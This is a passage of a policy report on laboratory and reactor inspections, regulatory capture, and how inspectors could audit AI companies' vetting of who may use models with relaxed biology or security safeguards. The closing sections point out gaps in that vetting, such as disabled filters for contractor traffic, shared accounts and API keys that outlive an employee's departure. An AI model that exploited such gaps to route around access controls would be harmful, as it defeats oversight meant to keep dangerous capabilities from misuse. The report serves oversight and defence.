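More recent figures are no clearer. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Analysis of FSAP Inspection Report Departures*, 48% of inspections in 2019 were unannounced. The pandemic then stopped unannounced inspections almost completely, and there were none in 2021. Their share recovered to 41% in 2023 and reached 62% in the first seven months of 2024, partly because few laboratories were due for renewal inspections, which the program now announces.

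Counts of serious findings do not clearly show that unannounced visits expose worse problems. Inspectors recorded 34 serious findings in 2021, when they announced every visit, 12 in 2022, when 4 visits were unannounced, and 28 in 2023, when 81 were. The main argument for unannounced visits is therefore that a laboratory could hide problems if it had notice. In 2017, HHS OIG suggested that CDC study which types of inspection work better unannounced.

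### Checking people, vials and doors

Inspectors work from standard checklists that the program publishes. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection* lists more than 30, including separate ones for security, records and training. Laboratories can therefore rehearse, and the program encourages them to use the checklists for their own inspections. Publishing the checklists reveals little, since the regulations are already public and inspectors still have to check whether each laboratory complies.

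Under the security rules, inspectors read the laboratory's security plan and check that staff follow it. They also check that the laboratory audits its inventory and holds drills. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must meet extra requirements. The records rules require an accurate inventory, a current list of people approved for access, and a log of who entered the areas containing pathogens, and when. Inspectors also check that each approved person has had the required training.

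These records are most useful when inspectors compare them with each other. If the entry log shows that a technician went into the freezer room on March 3, the inspector can check the name against the list of approved people and the training file. The program keeps its own national database of approved people, so the inspector does not have to rely on the laboratory's list. If the technician left the job in February, the laboratory has to explain the March entry.

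The inspector can also pick a vial listed in the inventory and ask to see it, then pick another from the freezer and look for it in the inventory. The first check can reveal a missing vial and the second an unrecorded one. Both depend on good records. At one laboratory, the inventory forms had no space to record who had moved a sample, how much they had moved or when, according to HHS OIG's *Entities Generally Met Federal Select Agent Program Internal Inspection Requirements* (2018).

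Missing vials usually turn out to be clerical errors. Laboratories reported nine losses in 2024. One laboratory later recovered its material, and the program attributed the other eight losses to poor record-keeping, such as staff using up a sample without updating the inventory. People may come to expect an innocent explanation, which would help a thief. A correct count also does less to rule out theft of bacteria than of uranium, because a thief could take a trace from a vial, put the vial back and grow more.

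### The security risk assessment

The FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group carries out the security risk assessment, an electronic records check for disqualifications listed in federal law. Anyone with a disqualification is a "restricted person" and cannot have access to select agents. An assessment is valid for three years and can support access at more than one laboratory.

In 2024 the program granted 4,210 new or renewed approvals and refused 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the United States unlawfully, six had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, and three used illegal drugs. One was under indictment, and one had a disqualifying legal ruling about their mental health. Four of the 18 appealed and lost.

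That is about one refusal for every 230 approvals, and the yearly number of refusals has stayed between 10 and 30 since 2015. The low rate could mean that the check stops very few dangerous people. It could also mean that people who know they would fail don't apply, or that employers have already turned them down. The check only searches records, so a skilled microbiologist with bad intentions and no criminal history would pass. Entry logs and inventories therefore still matter after someone has been approved.

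### The laboratory's own inspection

Each laboratory must inspect its own rooms every year, which in principle covers the long gaps between official visits. HHS OIG surveyed 21 laboratories and 24 CDC inspectors to assess how well this worked from 2013 to 2015.

Eighteen of the laboratories said they had inspected every room every year. One had done no inspections because its previous Responsible Official had not understood the job. CDC recorded 55 findings there in June 2015. In 2013, another had checked the room where it stored pathogens but not the two laboratories where staff used them. A third put off its 2015 inspection because of the holidays.

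The quality of the laboratories' own inspections was a bigger problem. Fifteen of the 24 CDC inspectors said these inspections were not always thorough enough. On average, the laboratories found problems in about one of the ten areas of regulation that CDC expected them to cover, while CDC's inspectors found problems in five. CDC found a problem in every area where a laboratory had found one.

HHS OIG chose its sample deliberately, so the results may not hold for other laboratories. Six laboratories inspected themselves after CDC's visit, when they might already have fixed what CDC found. But the other 14 inspected themselves before CDC's visit, by just over three months on average, and still missed most of what CDC found. Some CDC inspectors blamed the limits of self-policing and a reluctance to report bad results. Others thought laboratories saw self-inspection as a chore.

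Unclear instructions were also partly to blame. The program's guidance did not state which parts of the regulations a laboratory had to cover, and none of the paperwork that HHS OIG read covered all ten. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Policy Statement* (2019) required four: biosafety, security, incident response and training. This requirement is much clearer but also narrower. It leaves out the records rules, although inventory audits come under security.

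### What inspectors find

Inspectors nearly always record at least one finding. Between 2013 and 2015, CDC's inspectors recorded 8,111 findings in 500 inspections, and every laboratory had at least two. The median laboratory had 22 over the three years, and the highest total was 161.

Biosafety accounted for 31% of these findings and security for 29%. Bjork and Sosin (2017) found a similar balance in 296 inspections from 2014 and 2015, with 1,153 biosafety findings and 1,114 security findings, which they graded by risk.

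The pattern had changed by 2019 to 2023, when biosafety made up 44% of findings and security only 13%. Inspections averaged 3.1 findings in 2023, compared with about 16 in 2013 to 2015. Laboratories may have improved as they got used to the 2012 rules. But the earlier figure covers only CDC's inspections, and a fall that large probably also reflects a change in how inspectors count and group problems.

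The program now grades each finding as low, moderate or serious. A low finding is unlikely to pose an immediate threat, while a serious one may be an immediate danger to health or a sign that the laboratory needs to change how it works. About 75% of the findings from 2019 to 2023 were low and 5% were serious. Inspectors can also note "general concerns", which do not break the rules but might lead to a violation later. The laboratory does not have to respond to these.

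Inspectors know less about what goes unreported between visits than about what they see for themselves. From 2013 to 2015, 73% of laboratories reported no theft, loss or release of a pathogen. CDC officials told HHS OIG that they worried more about laboratories that had reported nothing for several years than about those that reported accidents. The worry is reasonable because reportable releases include torn gloves and small spills, which are hard to avoid entirely in a busy laboratory.

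The Federal Select Agent Program usually sends laboratories their inspection results within its target of 30 business days. In June 2026 it reported that it had issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, 88% of them on time, and that it had met the target every time in the previous three years. A lapse in government funding, which limited the program's work for 43 days in autumn 2025, caused 19 of the 20 late reports.

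Seven of the 164 reports were for visits in 2024, and 12 reports on visits in December 2025 were still to come. If each inspection produces one report, the program made about 169 inspections in 2025, 14% fewer than the year before. Its full annual report for 2025 would show the actual number, but in July 2026 the newest edition in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* was for 2024.

Outsiders see mostly totals like these. The NRC publishes its inspectors' reports on each reactor, but a completed FSAP checklist counts as sensitive information.

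### From a corrective plan to a criminal case

The program closes most findings once the laboratory has fixed the problem and uploaded satisfactory proof. For the most urgent problems, the program sends an "immediate action" finding within 10 business days, and the laboratory has another 10 to respond. The program issued only two of these in 2025.

If a laboratory has deeper problems, the program can offer it a corrective action plan with target dates and technical help. The plan is voluntary, but according to the program's *Compliance Infographics*, a laboratory that declines must fix everything within 30 days or risk losing its registration. Most laboratories would presumably accept the plan.

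The next step is suspension, which stops some or all of the laboratory's work with select agents until it has dealt with the danger. The program can revoke a registration if a laboratory repeatedly fails to comply or cannot meet the rules.

It can also refer a case to investigators at either department, who can seek fines of up to $250,000 per violation for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, according to CDC's *Enforcement of Select Agent and Toxin Regulations*. Fines can be much smaller. A Florida laboratory paid $100,000 to settle claims that it had sent a toxin to an unregistered recipient without permission, according to G2 Intelligence's *Florida Lab Pays $100K to Settle Claims of Violating Bioterrorism Law* (2018). Possible crimes go to the FBI, and criminal penalties go up to five years in prison. A referral can run alongside any of the other measures.

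The program seldom uses its strongest powers. From 2013 to 2015, CDC agreed on 16 corrective action plans and suspended four registrations, two of them for unauthorised transfers or access. It later reinstated all four, and it revoked no registrations. CDC also referred 19 matters to the FBI, which closed them all without criminal charges.

In 2024 the program suspended or revoked no registrations. One laboratory started a corrective action plan, and the program referred another to the Department of Agriculture's investigators over its inventory and records. The program notified the FBI of 14 matters, including the nine losses, a trespasser who never reached the registered rooms, and a suspected phishing email.

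The program concludes that most laboratories comply. No illnesses were reported from that year's releases, which supports this conclusion, and officials have little reason to close a laboratory when they can get a problem fixed in a month. But the program could also have few serious cases to punish because it misses them, since it visits some laboratories only once between renewals, often with months of notice.

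## Do inspectors catch the failures that matter?

Inspection records show only what inspectors caught, so a failure they missed becomes known only when something else reveals it. Investigators have examined two such failures in unusual detail, one at a reactor with two resident inspectors and the other at an Army laboratory that the Federal Select Agent Program had registered and inspected for years.

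### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle, one of the vertical tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel, when it tipped sideways. They examined the metal next to it and found a hole about the size of a pineapple. The hole went through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin stainless steel lining that could not be relied on to hold the reactor's pressure. The lining had bulged slightly and begun to crack, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004).

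The reactor's cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through cracks in the nozzle, and for at least four years the acid had eaten away the surrounding steel. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have started losing cooling water, and if the backup systems had also failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

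The leak left plenty of signs elsewhere in the building.

| Sign | Earlier level | Level before the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained leakage of reactor water | At most about 0.06 gallons a minute, 1995 to mid-1998 | 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, after a repair in 1999 |
| Cleaning acid out of the air coolers | Seldom needed | 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001 |
| Filters on the radiation monitors | Changed about once a month | Clogged hundreds of times, 1998 to 2002 |

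The resident inspectors knew about all of this, but it seemed to have an innocent explanation. The leak was well below the NRC's limit of 1 gallon a minute, and much of it had come from a faulty valve, which the plant repaired in 1999. The NRC judged the repair effective, although the leak was still at least two and a half times its old level. Cleaning the coolers became routine maintenance. When rust turned up in the filters, the NRC described the problem in its reports as a "distraction to plant personnel".

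Nobody at the NRC pressed the company on where the rest of the water was coming from, or which steel part was rusting. A plant official says that during a refuelling shutdown in 2000 he showed one of the resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid. The inspector did not remember it, and told GAO that he would not have thought it important and would have assumed the company would deal with the lid before restarting. The other resident said much the same. The company did not finish cleaning the lid, although it recorded the job as done.

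The inspectors failed mainly because they did not understand what they were seeing. Tests had shown that leaking boric acid could eat through about 4 inches of steel a year, even when the leak was too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly. Some NRC staff knew about these results but most did not, according to the agency's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*. The task force concluded that the NRC, the company and the industry could have prevented the damage.

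Problems elsewhere in the NRC's oversight also made the leak easier to miss. The regional office had no senior engineer for Davis-Besse for most of the year to June 1998 and again from September 1999 to May 2000. Its other staff were busy with plants that seemed to be in worse shape. The NRC considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it gave the plant less attention. From April 2000, the "more than minor" test kept the leak out of inspection reports, and Davis-Besse kept its Green rating until the month workers found the hole.

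More hours at the plant would probably not have been enough, because the residents had already seen the evidence. They needed better training or a specialist they could describe it to. Davis-Besse is therefore a weak argument against the 2026 cut in inspection hours itself, but a stronger one against losing specialists. The problem remained twelve years later. In the 2014 survey that Lochbaum reported, only 53% of residents said they could easily find out whom to ask at headquarters for technical help. Lochbaum, who had taught at the NRC's training centre, recalled a new recruit who did well in the course on one type of reactor and was promptly sent to a plant of the other type.

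The discovery started with an engineering problem at another plant, which gave the NRC a second chance to act quickly. In 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found dangerous cracks in several nozzles, and the NRC asked similar plants to check theirs by December 31. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until its plant's planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, but after negotiations the agency agreed to let it run until mid-February. GAO's consultants found serious flaws in the risk estimate behind that decision. The estimate was too low, yet it still exceeded the level of risk that the NRC generally accepted.

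Afterwards, the NRC required much more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors about boric acid and cracking. Its task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Repairs and the restart cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. The NRC rejected GAO's advice to find better ways of spotting a plant in decline and to write guidance on when to shut one down. The changes it made deal well with acid on reactor lids but do less to help inspectors catch problems they have not learned to recognise.

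### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax bacteria and used gamma radiation to kill the spores for other laboratories to use in developing defences such as detection tests. On May 22, 2015, a private company reported that some of the spores it had received were alive. Dugway still had 33 batches in stock, and 17 of them contained live spores. GAO counted 575 shipments of live anthrax from Dugway to 194 laboratories and contractors since 2004. The concentrations were low, and no laboratory worker is known to have caught the disease.

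An earlier warning came in 2007, when another customer tested a shipment from Dugway and found live anthrax. CDC investigators found that Dugway's own test had shown live bacteria and that Dugway had ignored the result. In *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program*, Demske (2015), then chief counsel at the HHS inspector general's office, testified that the office took two years to send Dugway a letter telling it to review its practices. A second letter followed in 2011, after three unauthorised shipments of botulinum toxin.

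Neither letter came with a fine. By July 2015 the office had fined 20 organisations a total of $2.4 million, but never a federal laboratory, because the money would only move from one part of the government to another. That reason is sensible, but without fines the regulator had few options between a letter and a suspension.

After 2007, inspectors had good reason to ask for the raw test results behind every batch that Dugway declared dead, but they don't seem to have done so. According to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015), they read the written procedures and checked the building's condition and cleanliness, but did not review how staff produced the batches. Inspectors came only every two or three years. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced visits and tended to cut back their work with dangerous pathogens while inspectors were there.

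CDC's Daniel Sosin told Congress that the program set broad standards and did not review each procedure at each laboratory, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016). This is understandable, because a large laboratory has thousands of procedures. But even an inspector with time to check only one procedure at Dugway should have checked how it killed spores. Once Dugway certified a batch as dead, the batch was no longer regulated, and Dugway could send it to laboratories that had no registration and no FBI-checked staff.

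Reading the certificates would not have been enough, because the Army found evidence that some Dugway staff had manipulated them or filled them in carelessly. Even tests done honestly can miss a few live spores. If a batch contains ten and the laboratory tests a twentieth of it, the test has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Scientists also did not know whether spores damaged by radiation could recover later. For these reasons, the Army could not say that better practice would have prevented the shipments. Dugway is therefore a less clear-cut failure of inspection than Davis-Besse, although the ignored test result of 2007 is much harder to excuse.

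CDC sent investigators to Dugway within days of the company's report in May 2015. But it only suspended the laboratory's registration in late August, after an Army team had taken samples inside the laboratory and found contamination where there should have been none. In July, Demske had asked Congress to give inspectors clearer powers to test material themselves and to interview anyone who had handled it.

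The response to Dugway was broader than the response to Davis-Besse. CDC asked for shipments of killed anthrax to stop until there were better standards for killing and testing it. Sosin (2015), in *Review of Department of Defense Anthrax Shipments*, said that after Dugway and other recent incidents, inspectors were putting more emphasis on whether staff followed their plans. The general who led the Army's investigation wanted unannounced inspections, to "see the lab working as it does on a daily basis" (*Army report*, The Christian Science Monitor).

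The Defense Department's own inspectors had done no better. The department's inspector general found that many of them lacked training, that they followed inconsistent standards, and that laboratories left the problems inspectors found uncorrected, according to National Geographic (2016). The department promised standard criteria and training, and a single register of results.

### What experiments have found

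Two failures cannot show whether inspection works in general, because nobody counts the failures that inspectors prevent. A fair test compares inspected sites with similar sites that inspectors did not visit. A few regulators have made such comparisons possible by choosing at random which sites to inspect.

California's workplace safety agency chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a House committee. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

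This is good evidence that an ordinary inspection by government officials with the power to impose penalties can make a workplace modestly safer. It doesn't show which part of the visit improved safety. Employers may have fixed the problems inspectors found, or just started paying more attention to safety.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that tested whether more inspection helps. It involved the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat and a sample of 960 industrial plants. The regulator roughly doubled its inspections at a randomly chosen group of plants, so it could not direct the extra visits to where it expected trouble. It cited the plants in this group more than twice as often, but they reduced their pollution only slightly.

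The likely reason is that the extra visits mostly went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it visited half of the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. An inspection the regulator chose cut pollution an estimated three times as much as a random one, even though the regulator had poor information about the plants.

So doubling the number of visits or citations can achieve very little, and the number of inspections a regulator completes can be a poor measure of its success. This also supports FSAP's practice of visiting high-scoring laboratories more often. But targeting can go wrong, as it did at Davis-Besse, where the NRC looked less closely partly because it had a good opinion of the plant. A regulator that relies entirely on targeting will seldom find out that it has misjudged a site, so it makes sense to keep a minimum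 level of inspection at every site.

American accreditors inspect hospitals without warning and stay for several days. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared older patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. In the inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days, against 7.21% in the other weeks. At major teaching hospitals the gap was wider, 5.93% against 6.41%.

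Those differences are small, and the study was not a randomised trial, although hospitals could not choose the week of the inspection. The most plausible explanation is that staff took more care while someone was watching, then went back to normal. Permanent inspectors might keep some of that extra care going, but staff might equally get used to them and stop taking it.

### What carries over to rare disasters

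All these studies measured frequent events, such as factory injuries and daily pollution. Major reactor accidents and laboratory-caused epidemics are too rare for the same method to work. If inspection cut major accidents by 9%, as it cut injuries in California, researchers would need more than 1,800 accidents among the uninspected sites alone to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect with the usual statistical test.

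Regulators therefore study smaller events, such as equipment failures and spills, and hope that whatever reduces those also reduces disasters. This works when both have the same causes, as when careless maintenance produces many small faults and occasionally a large one. But the hole at Davis-Besse grew for years while the plant's performance indicators stayed Green. Likewise, a thief who plans carefully may commit no minor violations before the theft.

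Some lessons do seem to carry over, because they concern how people behave rather than how often accidents happen. People take more care when they think someone may check. Inspectors do more good when they go to the right place, and they need someone to verify what the licensee tells them. But the 9% figure from California can't be applied to catastrophes. The effect there could be much smaller if inspectors mostly fix ordinary hazards, or larger if a single question from an inspector at the right moment prevents a meltdown.

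### Capture by money

Inspectors may also miss problems because they no longer want to find them. When a regulator or inspector comes to serve the interests of the firm it oversees, this is usually called capture. Capture rarely requires a bribe, since an auditor who depends on a client for next year's contract already has a reason to be lenient.

Plants in Gujarat used to choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

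The researchers then tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants in two cities. In a randomly chosen group of 233, the plants no longer picked their auditors. According to the research funder 3ie, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent agencies repeat some of their measurements. The auditors became more truthful and passed far fewer plants that were over the limit. The plants in this group also cut their pollution, and the regulator began changing its rules to make audits independent.

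This study is the best evidence for any remedy against capture, because it shows an effect on pollution as well as on paperwork. But several things changed at once, so the pool may have mattered less than the auditors' knowledge that someone might repeat their measurements. The study also concerned private auditors, whereas government inspectors already draw salaries that no single licensee controls. Nuclear plants pay fees that cover most of the NRC's budget, but they cannot choose their inspector or withhold fees because an inspector is strict.

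The hope of a future job is a subtler pressure, and might lead a bank examiner to go easy on a bank that could hire them. But strictness can make an examiner more attractive to employers, since a bank in trouble wants someone who knows the rules well. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of American bank regulators and found that more of them left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. That fits better with banks paying for expertise than with banks rewarding leniency, though it cannot rule out favours in individual cases.

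### Capture by familiarity

An inspector can also be captured by a company without gaining anything from it. Someone who spends every day with the company's staff, likes them and hears their explanations may gradually come to see problems the way they do.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not acted on the risks building up in large banks. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described staff who deferred to the banks and avoided confrontation. One person told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks on the job. Beim interviewed about two dozen people, who already knew how badly the crisis had turned out, so the interviews show that insiders recognised the problem but not how common it was.

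*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) offers a better comparison, because federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks on a fixed schedule, so the same bank faces both in quick succession. Federal examiners lowered banks' safety ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. States whose examiners were more lenient than their federal counterparts also had more bank failures. The study found no evidence that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting jobs in banking, and attributed the gap mainly to their greater concern for the local economy and partly to their having fewer resources.

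Factory audits offer more direct evidence that personal acquaintance may influence what inspectors report. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before, though this could be partly because the factories had improved since the last visit. They also reported fewer when the factory paid for the audit.

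Ignorance seems to explain Davis-Besse better than the residents' closeness to the plant's staff. Both residents said they would have trusted the company to clean the lid, but NRC officials at the regional office and at headquarters, who did not work alongside the staff, were just as willing to believe that FirstEnergy had things under control.

### Rules against capture

Regulators have several standard defences. Most of them are cheap and plausible, and hardly anyone has tested them.

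The NRC has long limited resident inspectors to seven years at one site, and the OCC moves the examiner in charge of each large bank after five. The factory audits suggest that inspectors who are new to a site find more problems. But a newcomer doesn't know what is normal there. An inspector who arrived at Davis-Besse in 2000 would have seen a steady leak of about 0.2 gallons a minute, and only someone who had been there in 1997, or who read the old logs, would have known that it used to be a third of that. A regulator that moves its inspectors should therefore make sure that each one leaves a good record, and should preferably avoid replacing both residents at once.

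Rotating inspections between agencies may work better than rotating individual inspectors. When state and federal examiners alternate, each knows that the other will soon look at the same bank. This exposes a lenient examiner in a way that limiting an examiner's time at a bank does not. Alternating is more expensive, because two agencies have to understand each bank, and the banks have to meet two standards.

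Bans on owning shares deal with the simplest conflict of interest. The NRC keeps a list of companies in which many of its employees, their spouses and their young children may not hold shares. There is little research on whether such bans change what inspectors find, but there are good reasons for them anyway. They cost almost nothing, and a plant's neighbours would reasonably distrust an inspector who lost money whenever the plant shut down.

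Cooling-off periods are harder to judge. Federal law bars senior bank examiners from working at a bank they recently examined until one year after they leave the government. This should weaken any temptation to please a particular bank. But if banks mostly hire examiners for their knowledge, a long ban could mainly discourage good people from becoming examiners. One year looks like a reasonable compromise, though there is too little evidence to say it is the right length.

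These rules on individual inspectors help little if the regulator itself belongs to the organisation it inspects. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the Federal Select Agent Program was in this position. CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the program, and both also run laboratories that it regulates.

The two agencies had tried to solve this by inspecting each other. APHIS agreed in 2012 to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 the agreement gave CDC the lead at all laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture. But APHIS led at least three inspections at the department's laboratories later that year, including one at a laboratory of its own. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change. That sounds more like confusion than a cover-up, but a safeguard is weak if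 officials can overlook it.

An earlier GAO report found a similar problem with enforcement. The program had referred several laboratories for investigation after they failed to kill pathogens completely, but it did not refer two 2014 cases at HHS, CDC's parent department. GAO blamed the lack of written criteria. Even if that is the whole explanation, a regulator outside HHS would not have been suspected of favoring its own department.

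Program officials defended the structure, saying that being inside CDC and APHIS gave inspectors access to scientists who could explain an unfamiliar technique, and to extra money and administrative help. CDC officials added that being in the agency's emergency response office had let them react quickly to Dugway. These are real advantages, and Davis-Besse shows what can happen when inspectors have no expert to ask. But the program also tried to limit how much it relied on those scientists because of the conflict of interest. Great Britain gives the job to a separate health and safety agency.

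Both departments agreed with all 11 of GAO's recommendations and kept the program where it was. According to GAO's later updates, they adopted a joint procedure in December 2017 and now check before each inspection that the right agency is leading it. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence, and a program official said an independent board would keep the risks under review. GAO has closed all 11 of its recommendations as implemented, but the joint procedure is narrower than the 2015 agreement. It requires CDC to lead inspections only at laboratories that APHIS itself owns, which apparently leaves APHIS free to lead inspections of its department's other laboratories.

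## How could an inspector check who is allowed to use a scientific AI?

AI companies already restrict who may use their strongest models for sensitive science. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public but passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Biologists who want the stronger model's answers have to go through vetting, in which the company checks who they are, where they work and why they need access. An inspector would want to know whether the company does these checks and whether anyone gets access without them.

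### What applicants have to show

Anthropic runs two vetting programmes, both of which can give users Mythos, a version of its best model with looser safeguards. The programme for life scientists, developed with the US government, had enrolled only its first participants by September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The *Cyber Verification Program* sets out much more detailed rules for the other programme, which is for computer security specialists and has three tiers. These rules give the best idea of what a mature programme for scientists might look like.

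| Tier | Who may apply | Main evidence | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity check, description of the work, promises about account security | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team (simulated attacks) | Organisations | The same, plus evidence such as accreditation, certified staff or past test reports | 75 | Two weeks |
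| Specialized (critical systems such as power grids) | Organisations | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a reason why the Red Team tier is not enough | 25 | None |

Anthropic decides on applications, but it reviews every one for the top tier together with the US government. It prefers evidence it can check for itself, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

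Applicants must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. A separate company, Persona, collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can view them on Persona's platform but keeps no copies, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*. An inspector who read only the files on Anthropic's systems would therefore miss some of the most important evidence.

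OpenAI has separate programmes for biology and security. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and employer, authority to apply for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The customer must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. At launch, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model, only to selected business customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In an earlier scheme for selected institutions, OpenAI also considered biosafety and security controls, and even approved institutions could not get answers about making weapons, according to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*.

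Vetting is weakest where the company takes the customer's word. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they protect their accounts properly, and OpenAI asks biology customers to confirm that they have controls against misuse by their own staff. Neither company's published requirements include a visit to the customer.

Both companies can withdraw access at their discretion. Access can also lapse for technical reasons. Since September 1, 2026, individual members of OpenAI's security programme have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or go back to the standard level of access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

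Applicants Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days. This is fair to honest people who forgot a document, but it also gives impostors another try with better paperwork. Inspectors should therefore read some rejected applications and check whether the same people later gained access under another name.

### Checking organisations or checking people

The FBI checks each person who will handle a dangerous pathogen, but AI companies mostly approve organisations. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the company grants access to a customer, which then assigns it to a group of its own people. At the Defense tier, a large customer's administrator can add colleagues without a new application, but at the two higher tiers the administrator can add only members of the team named in the application. The operator may therefore know a great deal about a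 university but almost nothing about the student using the AI.

The NRC's rules for reactor workers are stricter. Section 73.56 requires a plant to investigate people before letting them into its protected areas without an escort. The plant verifies their identity and checks their employment history, credit history and reputation. It also gets a criminal records check from the FBI and has a psychologist or psychiatrist assess them. Supervisors and colleagues must then report worrying behaviour, and workers must report their own arrests. The plant repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years.

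An AI operator could easily copy the division of work in this system, in which the plant makes the decisions and the NRC inspects how it makes them. Observation by colleagues is harder to copy. A reactor worker sees the same people every day, but an AI operator never meets its users and has to rely on their employers to notice if something is wrong. Giving a psychological assessment to every chemist who uses a model would be slow, expensive and rather intrusive, but it might be reasonable for the few who can get answers the operator withholds from everyone else.

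### From the user list to the live account

An inspector would start by getting a list of everyone who can use the restricted model. The list should come directly from the system that controls access, because a spreadsheet that staff prepared for the visit could leave people out. It should include employees, contractors, outside testers and anyone who reaches the model through another company's platform.

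An inspector who asks only for a list of customers would miss contractors' accounts. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months.

To test whether the list is complete, the inspector can pick some accounts from the billing records or server logs and check whether each one is on it, just as laboratory inspectors pick vials from the freezer and look for them in the inventory.

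The inspector then draws a random sample of files and traces each one from start to finish. The file for a virologist at a small vaccine company, for example, should contain the application, the evidence, the name of whoever approved it, and the reason. If the reviewer approved access for six people but nine have it in the live system, the AI company has to explain the other three. The inspector also checks the dates, because an approval that came before the identity check suggests that the check was a formality.

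A file that looks in order can still contain false information, so the inspector needs to confirm some facts without the operator's help. The inspector can look up the vaccine company in a government register and call its switchboard, using a number that did not come from the application, to ask whether the virologist works there and whether the company knows about the account. If a customer's administrator chose the users, the inspector may have to ask the customer for its own records.

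An account may be shared if it is active in two distant cities within an hour, or if it sends questions all day and all night. A travelling employee or an automated program could also explain these patterns, but either pattern justifies a call to the customer.

Resellers need a separate check because their customers may never have applied to the operator. Anthropic requires separate approval before a security firm uses the programme's extra access for client work. Under the services arrangement, clients receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and cannot query the model themselves. An inspector could sign up as an ordinary client of one of these firms to check whether it follows these rules.

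Some limits are simple to test directly. A Red Team customer with more than 75 users is supposed to lose the special access entirely until it removes the extra users. The inspector can ask the operator to set up a dummy customer and add a 76th user, then check whether the customer loses the access.

Finally, the inspector can check how quickly access ends when someone leaves. The inspector can ask several customers for the names and leaving dates of former staff and compare these with the access records. If a chemist left on March 6 and the model answered a question from their account on March 12, either the customer was slow to report the departure or the operator was slow to act on it. The inspector can also have a customer remove a test user and time how long the model keeps answering that user.

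Closing a departing employee's account may not be enough. Software often connects to a model with an API key, a string of characters that works without anyone logging in. Anthropic's Defense tier accepts keys that last up to seven days, though it will stop accepting them after December 15, 2026. Until then, an employee who had copied a new key before leaving could use it for most of a week if nobody cancelled it.

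### How many files to read

Reading every file would take too long at a large operator, but a fairly small random sample can show whether the vetting generally works. If a share *p* of the files is defective, the chance that *n* random files are all sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 5% of files defective, the chance that 59 files are all sound is 0.95^59, or 4.8%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one defective file. If only 1% are defective, a 95% chance requires about 299 files. The sample size needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the share of defective files.

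The table assumes 10,000 users with one file each, but the sample sizes hardly depend on the length of the list. Samples this size work well for finding faults that affect many files, such as a reviewer who skips the employer check on busy days, but badly for finding a single impostor.

| Bad files among 10,000 | Chance that 300 random files include one | Files needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
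| 500 | Almost certain | 59 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
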